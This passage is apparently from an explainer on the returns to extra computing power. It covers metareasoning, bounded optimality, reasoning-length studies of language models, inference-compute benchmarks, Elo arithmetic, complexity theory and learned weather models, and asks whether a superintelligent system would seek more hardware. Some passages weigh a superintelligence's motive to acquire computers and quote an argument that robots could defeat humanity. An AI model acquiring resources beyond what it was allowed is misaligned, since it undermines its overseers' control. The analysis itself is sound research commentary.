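Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule favours another computation, the best possible policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon. It can be useful even where its assumption is false. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general, yet their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule that looks several computations ahead, but only at computations about one option at a time.

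A more complete approach, called a metalevel decision process, treats thinking as a series of decisions. At each step, the agent can either use resources on another computation, which may change its beliefs, or stop and take the option with the highest expected value given its current beliefs. Small processes can have exact solutions, but in larger ones the agent needs to learn a good policy from experience.

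*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for estimating the benefit of one more computation. If the agent continues sensibly afterwards, that benefit should lie between the benefit of stopping right after the computation and the benefit of knowing everything. The program estimates it as a weighted mixture of such quantities and learns the weights by trial and error. In the test task, an agent could collect up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. The learned policy scored at most 5.19 per cent below the best possible policy, and on average 20.3 per cent above the short-sighted rule. The researchers chose small problems partly because they could calculate the right answer for comparison.

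### Bounded optimality

Choosing which computations to run is difficult, so some researchers judged an agent by its whole program instead of by each decision. An agent has bounded optimality if no other program that could run on the same hardware would do better in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, contrast this with a chess program that would eventually find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal program may often make the wrong move, but it must play as well overall as any program could on that machine.

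Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as their example. Nobody has a general method for constructing them, so bounded optimality is mostly a standard for judging agents rather than a way to build them. By this standard, the value of a larger machine is the score of the best program it can run minus the score of the best program the smaller machine can run. As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, extra hardware that an agent can leave unused can't lower the score unless somebody else reacts to it.

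### When a rival is watching

More computing power can do harm, however, when other agents may react. Russell and Subramanian describe a result by Abraham Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose two perfect reasoners play it for a fixed number of rounds. Each will betray the other in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Neyman showed that if both players are simple machines with limited memory, they can settle into a mostly cooperative pattern and both do better than the perfect reasoners.

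Neyman's result concerns how much the players can work out, but an agent can also lose by letting a rival see it think. If a buyer spends an hour considering a price, the seller may guess that the price is close to acceptable and refuse to lower it. In the flood example, suppose both plans need the help of a landowner, who notices the delay and demands a payment of 2. Plan A is then worth 8, and plan B is worth 3 or 11. Thinking would give the system 9.5 on average, but it would have got 10 by choosing plan A at once. An agent in this position would do better to think in private or commit early.

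### Language models that reason for too long

Leaving aside costs and rivals, more thinking should never make a decision worse on average, because an agent that learns nothing useful can keep its first choice. But this assumes that the agent weighs each new result correctly, and language models sometimes don't. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

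In one task, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, and has to count the fruits. The question also contains up to five irrelevant statements, such as statements about probabilities. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. When it was asked to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

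DeepSeek R1 had a much larger drop, from 70 to 30 per cent with five distractors, but the evidence that longer reasoning caused it is weaker. The drop appeared only when the length of reasoning was left to the model and the researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The model may have reasoned for longer because it was already confused. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes randomly assigning different reasoning budgets to the same model on the same question, which would help separate the two explanations.

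Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, and they tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Those models did not lose accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer, and OpenAI's o3 improved on a version of the counting task that used computer code as the distraction. Better training may also remove the problem. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound did much worse with longer reasoning until the researchers trained it by rewarding good reasoning as well as correct answers. Longer reasoning then helped, up to a point. When they also penalised inefficient reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent after about 35 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

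### Teaching models to ration their thinking

A model also has to decide which problems to put effort into. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model could see how many points every question was worth and had one token budget for the whole exam. Under the stopping rule, each model should have used its tokens where they would add the most points.

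Instead, the models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens towards the end. On the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort spent on it was −0.48, while the correlation between points and effort was only 0.11. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on only 23 per cent of the questions in the longest exams. Instructions to plan made the models spread their effort more evenly, but the points still had little influence on it. The study tested open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest models may do better.

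De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to do this better by including the value of computation in the reward. They had a model write four chains of reasoning for each question, then scored each chain by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token. They then trained the model on the chains that scored above average. Two small Llama models trained this way used 23 and 32 per cent fewer tokens than the same models trained with an earlier method that rewarded only correct answers. Their average accuracy was slightly higher, although the margins of error overlapped.

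The score in this training differs from the value of computation because it measures what a chain of reasoning has already achieved. De Sabbata and colleagues, who knew the correct answer, could calculate it afterward. An agent facing a new problem has to guess what its reasoning will achieve before doing it. The trained model can only rely on habits it has learned about which questions benefit from more thought.

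*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict explicitly, before starting a problem, how much reasoning it will take, and to decide whether to attempt it. Further training taught them to share a fixed budget among several problems. In mathematics, this raised scores by as much as 417 per cent over the best competing method on the same underlying model, though a percentage that large can come from a low starting score.

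*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to decide when a model should stop reasoning. The upper one stops it when it is confident enough in its answer, and the lower one when the problem looks unsolvable. Each can cause mistakes, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer or close to solving a problem that looks unsolvable. The user chooses how much of this risk to accept, and the method sets the thresholds to match.

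## How much performance extra computing power has bought

The stopping rule requires an estimate of how much the next computation will help. Nobody can measure that for a superintelligent system, but researchers have recorded how much existing programs improved with more computing power. Many of these records show roughly logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same gain. Going from one machine to ten then helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred, although the first step takes nine extra machines and the second takes ninety.

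### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. Their chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship, and their Go data start in 1990. The weather forecasts come from the US agency NOAA, and the protein results come from a regular competition in which programs predict the shape a protein folds into. The oil data cover only BP's exploratory offshore wells. BP uses computers to map underground rock from the way sound waves travel through it.

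In each field, a straight line was fitted to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the performance gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. The share of variation in performance that the line explains shows how closely the data follow it, and 100 per cent is a perfect fit.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
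|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | average error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory drilling | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

Chess shows why the returns on extra computing power might be logarithmic. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking five ahead would mean evaluating 100,000. Each extra move would therefore take ten times as much computing power.

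In weather forecasting, the gains in accuracy look small compared with the growth in computing power. The average error of NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the growth rate Thompson and colleagues measured, the agency's computing power increased more than a hundred-million-fold over the same period. Much of the added power went into dividing the atmosphere into smaller blocks.

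The protein and oil figures are much weaker than the others. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from the protein competition and found usable figures for computing power in only five, so one unusual program could change the slope a great deal. They also looked at a cleaner test, in which a single protein program, Rosetta, tried more candidate shapes and only the computing power changed. In their regression, a tenfold increase in computing power raised the score by 0.003 to 0.008 on what appears to be a scale of 0 to 1, or less than one point out of 100. They describe this as 3 to 8 per cent, which may be a misplaced decimal point. If that reading is right, most of the 6.7 points came from better programs that also used more hardware.

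The analysis of oil exploration was meant to cover four companies, but two had too little data and Chevron's figures looked unreliable, which left BP. Each tenfold increase in computing power was estimated to raise BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so this estimate alone implies a rise of 228 points, which is impossible. It makes sense only together with a second estimate, that the success rate with the same computing power fell by 14 points every year as the easy sites ran out. A small error in that yearly decline would considerably change the estimated benefit of computing power.

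Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to hardware alone also includes some of the gains from software. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue used vastly more hardware to beat him. They acknowledge that their figures include the changes in software needed to make use of larger machines.

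There are two reasons to think that the computing power itself caused much of the improvement. First, engineers in these fields test the effect directly. For example, NOAA can let a forecast that normally has one hour run for two, and see whether the result is better before asking for a machine twice as fast. Second, the owners of these computers have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them, which they would probably not have done if the machines didn't help.

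Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter statistical test, which compares changes in performance between successive data points with changes in computing power. In Go, the gain from a tenfold increase barely changed, at 209 points. In chess it dropped to 93 points, and computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation. The drilling gain halved to 22 percentage points, and only the three-day weather forecasts still showed a clear effect. This test may be too strict, since programmers need time to adapt to a new machine. The Deep Blue team, who had practical reasons to get the number right, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points.

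The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. For chess the factor was about 1.12. Both kinds of curve fit the data reasonably well, but their predictions would differ for a machine a million times larger.

### What 242 Elo points are worth

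Logarithmic returns sound disappointing, but against an opponent they can be decisive. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, so two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. If one of them gets ten times the computing power and gains 242 rating points, its expected score rises to about 0.80. With a hundred times the computing power, it gains 484 points and its expected score rises to about 0.94.

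Even doubling the computing power would add 73 points, for an expected score of 60 per cent. That is a modest advantage in a single game, but a player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game has about a 98 per cent chance of winning a match of 101 games without draws. If the lower estimate of 93 points is correct, ten times the computing power gives an expected score of 63 per cent and a hundred times gives 74 per cent, so the player with more hardware still wins most long matches.

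The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, and with logarithmic returns that difference depends only on the ratio of the two players' computing power. If both players increase their computing power tenfold, neither gains an advantage over the other. A player therefore has a reason to keep buying computing power for as long as its rival does, even when its absolute skill is already far beyond what anyone needs.

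Without a rival, the same kind of return may be worth much less. A forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate helps only if it changes a decision, and the river in the flood example doesn't become harder to predict when the system buys more computers.

### Language models with larger budgets

The most thorough test on recent AI models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced systems. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much more inference compute than testers usually allow, measured by the total number of tokens they read and wrote.

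In the main experiment, six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 worked on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one condition, it was told whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other, only that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working text grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. The researchers also added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to twelve models.

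The table compares the largest budget that testers typically use with the largest budget in the experiment. The last column shows each gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming logarithmic returns between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
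| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase in compute is close to FrontierMath's. It looks like a poor use of extra compute in the fourth column because its budget rose by only 37 per cent. HealthBench scores barely moved, even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. Medical advice may depend mostly on a model's existing knowledge, though McFadyen and colleagues say that their method or the grading could also be responsible.

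The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by 8.3 points. The gain also varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the models were still improving when their budgets ran out. They counted a model as levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On a set of 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which levelled off early in the attack, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which levelled off with most of the steps complete. On HealthBench,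 every model levelled off within the typical budget.

Without feedback, at least 92 per cent of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, even though it had tokens left. Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing more submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Extra computing power helps an agent more when it can check its own work, as a programmer can by running the code, than when it has to guess whether it is finished.

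Newer models generally did more with a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks (the main five and the short hacking exercises), and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

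If this pattern continued, a superintelligent system would gain more from each extra machine than current models do. In the same study, however, newer models tended to gain less from submitting further answers on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, because they solved more problems on the first try. A system that solves a problem on its first try doesn't need a larger computing budget for that problem, though it could move on to harder ones.

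The scoring somewhat overstates the benefit of extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues credited each attempt with its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, so the curves could never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. But they used one simple setup for every task, and a setup designed for a particular benchmark might have scored higher with the same number of tokens.

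The same bend appears among smaller models that anyone can download. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on mathematics and science questions. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute per question, then levelled off, below 10^16 operations on easy arithmetic problems and at much higher compute on competition mathematics. The study compared different models rather than giving one model more time, so part of the rise reflects better models. It also found that 97 per cent of the models used more compute on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Many of those longer attempts should have ended sooner under the stopping rule.

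### One long attempt or ten short ones

An agent with a fixed amount of computing power can spend it all on one line of reasoning or divide it among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. The ten shorter attempts raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench. They added only about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and about 6 on TerminalBench.

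Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress on the problem. Ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 or 10 million on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

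These figures assume that someone can pick the right answer from the ten, which is easy when a computer can test the answers but hard when only an expert can judge them. The result also affects which hardware is useful, because ten separate attempts can run on ten machines in different cities, while a single long attempt gains more from a faster machine than from a second one.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

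Most benchmarks contain problems that people have already solved, which limits what we can learn from them about very capable systems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Bloom selected them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

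AI systems had solved some of Erdős's problems before, but with different models, budgets and amounts of help. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the new benchmark as a more rigorous test. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, so a complete run costs no more than $20,400. Of the first five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent) and the other four solved none.

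According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems (25 per cent) had been solved by 29 October 2026. This count includes solutions found with or without AI, at any cost. Larger budgets and repeated attempts probably explain part of the difference between 3 and 25 per cent. But newer models and human mathematicians also contributed, so the comparison can't show how much another $300 would have bought.

A better model may have mattered more than extra computing power in OpenAI's recent mathematical results. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts of results in October 2026. The model used an average of about three hours' worth of compute for each solution it found, mostly with a single standard prompt. It is unclear whether that average includes failed attempts, or how many machines worked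 at once, so each solution may have taken much more compute than the average suggests. Even so, the model seems to have solved many problems that earlier systems had failed to solve, without using an enormous amount of compute on each one.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post (djbinder, 2026), reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Minsky's example, on 20 November. If the proof is correct, finding it took only a tiny fraction of existing hardware, whereas Minsky's machine might have consumed the Earth to do so. A machine with that goal could still want more computers to find the proof sooner or to check it again, but it would have much less reason to want a planet's worth.

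### Training a better model instead

Using 100 times as much training compute may improve a system about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Toby Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both Andy Jones's 2021 work on programs that play board games and a later analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson suggest this.

Thinking for longer can still take less compute than training a better model if the system won't use the new model enough. Suppose training the current model took T operations, and answering all its future questions at the present level of effort would take U. Training with 100 times the compute adds 99T operations, while thinking 1,000 times as long about every question adds 999U. Training therefore takes less compute if U is more than about a tenth of T, even if the new model uses ten times as much compute per answer. A system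 with a single hard question should usually think for longer, while one that expects a steady stream of questions should train a better model. The estimates behind this threshold come from systems much weaker than today's, so it may have changed.

More recent work has looked at what larger models can do that smaller ones can't. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five versions of DeepSeek-R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models had to do simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of between 2 and 500 numbers. For each model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew:

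p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the length of the list, p0 is the chance of success on the shortest lists, and p∞ is the chance on extremely long lists, where the model may only be guessing. The number ν sets how quickly performance falls as lists get longer, so a model with a larger ν can handle longer lists. For addition, ν rose from about 26 in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest.

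On average, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.69. Doubling a model's size therefore let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long, and a tenfold increase let it handle lists about 4.9 times as long. Laber and colleagues correctly describe these returns as diminishing, but they are far better than logarithmic returns, under which each tenfold increase in size would only add a fixed number of items to the list.

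However, larger models didn't reach the right answer in fewer tokens, and each token takes more operations in a larger model, so every correct answer required more computation. The experiment used small models, and an ordinary computer program could do all the tasks instantly, so the exponent of 0.69 may not apply to harder work or to the strongest systems.

### The dispute over rising costs

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that people overestimate what inference compute achieves because of how companies draw their charts. The example is OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy rises in a straight line, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. The line would look much flatter if each step added the same amount of compute.

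OpenAI's next model, o3, did very well on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. But its most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1's cheapest, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Because OpenAI never tested the two models with the same amount of compute, its chart could not show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from using more compute.

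A straight line on such a chart doesn't show that a model is reasoning well, either, because researchers got similar lines by running ordinary models thousands of times on the same problems and keeping the best answers. Ord suggests looking for a steeper line or a higher ceiling instead. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves that can't affect its choice, can double the slope, because the program then has to examine only the square root of the number of positions it would otherwise need to see equally far ahead.

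Ord later found that, on several benchmarks, 100 times as much inference compute raised scores from about 20 to about 80 per cent. Scores rose only half as steeply with the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers strengthen whatever worked. A hundredfold increase in that kind of training raised o1's score from about 33 to 66 per cent, so going from 20 to 80 would take a 10,000-fold increase.

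Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of their training compute. If it adds 1 per cent to the total, multiplying it by ten makes the total only about 1.1 times as large. Once it makes up half of the total, multiplying it by ten makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers were close to this point, and that most further gains of this kind would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model.

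Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. The paper estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, in line with the price falls described earlier. At that rate, something that takes 100 times the normal budget today would fit within the normal budget in two to three years.

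The reply also questions the figure of 10,000. Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts that mostly had no numbers on the horizontal axis. Other researchers, working on a much smaller scale, found that one method of reinforcement learning gave more than twice the slope of another. The criticism seems fair, since the figure describes how OpenAI trained a few early models and developers have had time to find better methods. The October 2026 results in mathematics also count somewhat against Ord's expectation, if three hours is a fair measure of what each solution took.

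Ord's and Epoch AI's figures on the cost of inference mostly describe different things. Ord's show what an agent gains by spending more today with the model it has, while Epoch AI's show what the same performance will cost later, after people have built better models and chips. Ord's figures therefore apply to an agent that has to act now, since it can't use next year's prices. If it can wait, it may do better to postpone some of its computing, unless a rival would use the delay to get ahead.

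Rising spending per task can also mean that the tasks are getting larger. If a model writes a program that would take a person forty hours instead of one, it may use forty times as many tokens without becoming any less efficient. To check for this, one can divide the model's cost by what a person would charge for the same work. Running o3 on a puzzle that a person would solve for $3 cost $3,000, a ratio of 1,000, and most of that money went toward a little more accuracy on a small task. If the ratio stays the same while the tasks get longer, the extra compute is being used to complete more work.

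A system that can take on a task a hundred times as large, such as planning flood defences for a hundred valleys instead of one, could use a hundred times the computing power with little or no loss of output per machine.

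## Modelling more variables

Adding detail to the model of one valley can increase the computing needed much faster than modelling more valleys does, because a new variable may interact with all the others. The size of the increase depends on how the variables are connected.

### What one more variable costs

Suppose the flood system describes the valley with 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the soil is soaked, whether a certain culvert is blocked, and whether the lower road is under water. The most complete model would be a table with a probability for every combination of answers. Each new variable doubles the number of combinations, so a table for n variables has 2^n entries. For 30 variables that is about a billion, and a 31st would add another billion.

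The system can do without nearly all of these entries if each variable depends directly on only a few others. Whether the lower road floods might depend on the river level, the nearest culvert and the nearest pump. Once the system knows those three, the amount of snow upstream doesn't change its estimate of whether the road will flood. Three yes-or-no influences have 2^3 = 8 combinations, so eight probabilities are enough for one variable and 240 for all 30. A 31st variable then adds eight entries instead of a billion.

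A small table doesn't guarantee a quick answer, though. If the system knows only that it is raining and that one gauge is high, it has to add up the probabilities of every combination of values for the variables it hasn't observed. In the worst case, the work needed for an exact answer still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ventilator program had only 37 variables, but narrowing the bounds on a probability still worked better than waiting for its exact value.

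How much extra hardware helps therefore depends on how steeply the work grows with the number of variables. The table shows how a thousandfold increase in computing power would affect a system that can now handle at most 30 variables.

| Work grows as | Example | Gain from 1,000 times the computing power | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Reading every gauge once | 1,000 times as many variables | 30,000 |
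| N^3 | Assigning pumps that don't affect one another | 10 times as many | 300 |
| 2^N | Filling in the complete table | About 10 more | 40 |

In the last row, every tenfold increase in computing power adds about 3.3 variables, whether the system starts with 30 or 3,000. Chess programs get logarithmic returns from looking further ahead for the same reason.

### What complexity theory rules out

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Keith Adams, who was involved in starting the AI laboratory FAIR, uses it in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term* (2026) to argue that fears of superintelligence are overblown. Adams says that hard problems would limit any AI just as they limit people. The theory's results apply to a problem and not to a particular program, so they hold for cleverer programs too.

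Adams's examples include finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities and choosing the most valuable set of items a bag can hold. These problems are NP-complete, like the newspaper's truck problem. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but most experts believe no method can find one quickly in every case, though nobody has proved this. Such a method would break the cryptography people use today.

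*10 quick takes about AGI* explains that, if the experts are right, no deterministic method can efficiently solve every instance of such a problem. But an agent rarely needs to do that. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern lists several ways around the difficulty. A program can make random choices and accept a small chance of error, or use a method that is slow in the worst case but fast on the cases that come up in practice. It can also specialise in one kind of data, or settle for an answer close to the best.

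The round-trip problem shows how well this can work. Researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 locations, even though checking every tour would be hopeless. They have also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one.

An agent can also simplify the problem by changing the environment. If a warehouse robot is poor at finding its way by sight, its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it always knows where it is. In the valley, the system could ask a crew to fit a grille to a culvert and keep it clear, instead of modelling how branches collect there.

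An online commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, agrees that worst-case results can mislead but points out that many problems are hard in practice too, such as working out who would win a game of Go from a randomly chosen position. Predicting chaotic systems may be another. The commenter doesn't think this difficulty would make AI safe, and neither does the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Gwern quotes him as arguing that robots could defeat humanity without solving such problems in general, because they would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution.

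Complexity theory is little help in judging whether an AI could outdo people, but it does bear on how much hardware an AI would want. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if each improvement in intelligence is harder than the last, an AI that redesigns itself will slow down. Gwern replies that this assumes a fixed amount of computing power, and an AI could get more. If each improvement took much more computation than the last, the AI would have a reason to acquire hardware.

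Good approximations weaken that reason. Once a tour is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, even a planet full of computers could shorten it by no more than that. The last fraction of a per cent can still matter when there are rivals. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a major advantage by cutting the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes.

### Finer grids in weather models

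A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It then calculates how neighbouring blocks affect one another over a short time step, and repeats this until it reaches the time of the forecast. Anything much smaller than a block, such as a single thunderstorm, appears only as a rough average.

Halving the length, width and height of every block in a weather model produces eight times as many blocks, so Thompson and colleagues estimate that doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computing. The time step often has to be halved too, because air crosses a smaller block sooner and the calculation can break down if the weather skips a whole block in one step. Doubling the resolution then takes 16 times as much computing, so a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the grid only 5.6 times as fine.

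The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which Thompson and colleagues call the global leader in forecasting models, reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Even with the same number of vertical layers and no other changes, that would take about 540 times as many blocks and 23 times as many time steps, or roughly 13,000 times as much computing. Many forecasters would like a 1-kilometre grid with 200 layers and 100 variables, which would need a further 2,000-fold increase in computing. The finer grid would represent mountain ranges much better, which matters because a ridge can determine which valley the rain runs into.

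### Weather models that learn from past weather

Since 2022, forecasters have been able to use learned weather models, which need much less computing power. These are neural networks that developers train on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. They don't solve the physical equations, so they can take much longer time steps. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) presents a model that moves forward half a day at a time and produces a 30-day forecast in 3.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

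*Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) compares several of these models on five-day forecasts for 2020. The models predicted the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather. Google DeepMind developed GraphCast and GenCast, and Huawei developed Pangu-Weather. The last column shows average squared error relative to ECMWF's main physics model, converted from the paper's skill scores.

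| Model | Year | Energy per forecast (kWh) | Error compared with the physics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 2022 | 0.000062 | 28% higher |
| Pangu-Weather | 2023 | 0.00041 | 7% lower |
| GraphCast | 2023 | 0.0011 | 20% lower |
| GenCast | 2024 | 0.30 | 26% lower |

Learned models seem to have diminishing returns too. GraphCast used about 18 times as much energy as Keisler's model and had 38 per cent less error. GenCast then used about 270 times as much energy as GraphCast and reduced error by a further 8 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to GenCast, because it also predicts a range of possible outcomes.

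The paper gives no energy figure for the physics model. ECMWF put its first learned model into daily use in February 2025 and reports that a forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy needed with its physics model (ECMWF 2025). In July it introduced a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts (ECMWF 2025). Both learned models beat physics models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. In the United States, NOAA launched its own learned models that December, one of which uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its physics-based counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

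Forecasts of tropical storms have also improved. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary comparison covering 13 Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics model. The comparison left out ECMWF's physics model, which has a stronger record. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are now as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which it equates to about a decade of progress.

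The newest models can run on very little hardware. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) presents ASTRA, which can make fifty 15-day forecasts in under 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. On a measure that compares the whole range of predictions with what happened, ASTRA and GenCast both had 7.1 per cent less error than ECMWF's set of physics forecasts. The lead grew to 8.3 per cent when the researchers scored the physics model against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, instead of ECMWF's own estimate of conditions. The table above also uses ERA5, so it may slightly overstate the learned models' advantage.

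In this case, a change of method cut the energy needed by a factor of about a thousand, which matches the increase in computing power in the first table. These savings apply only to making a forecast, not to training the model. Some models also need little computation to train, and Sonny-ENS took 2.7 days on one processor. But the learned models depend on a great deal of earlier computation, because their training data came mostly from decades of physics-based modelling on supercomputers. Kleist, quoted in TechSpot, credits these data with much of the skill of NOAA's new models.

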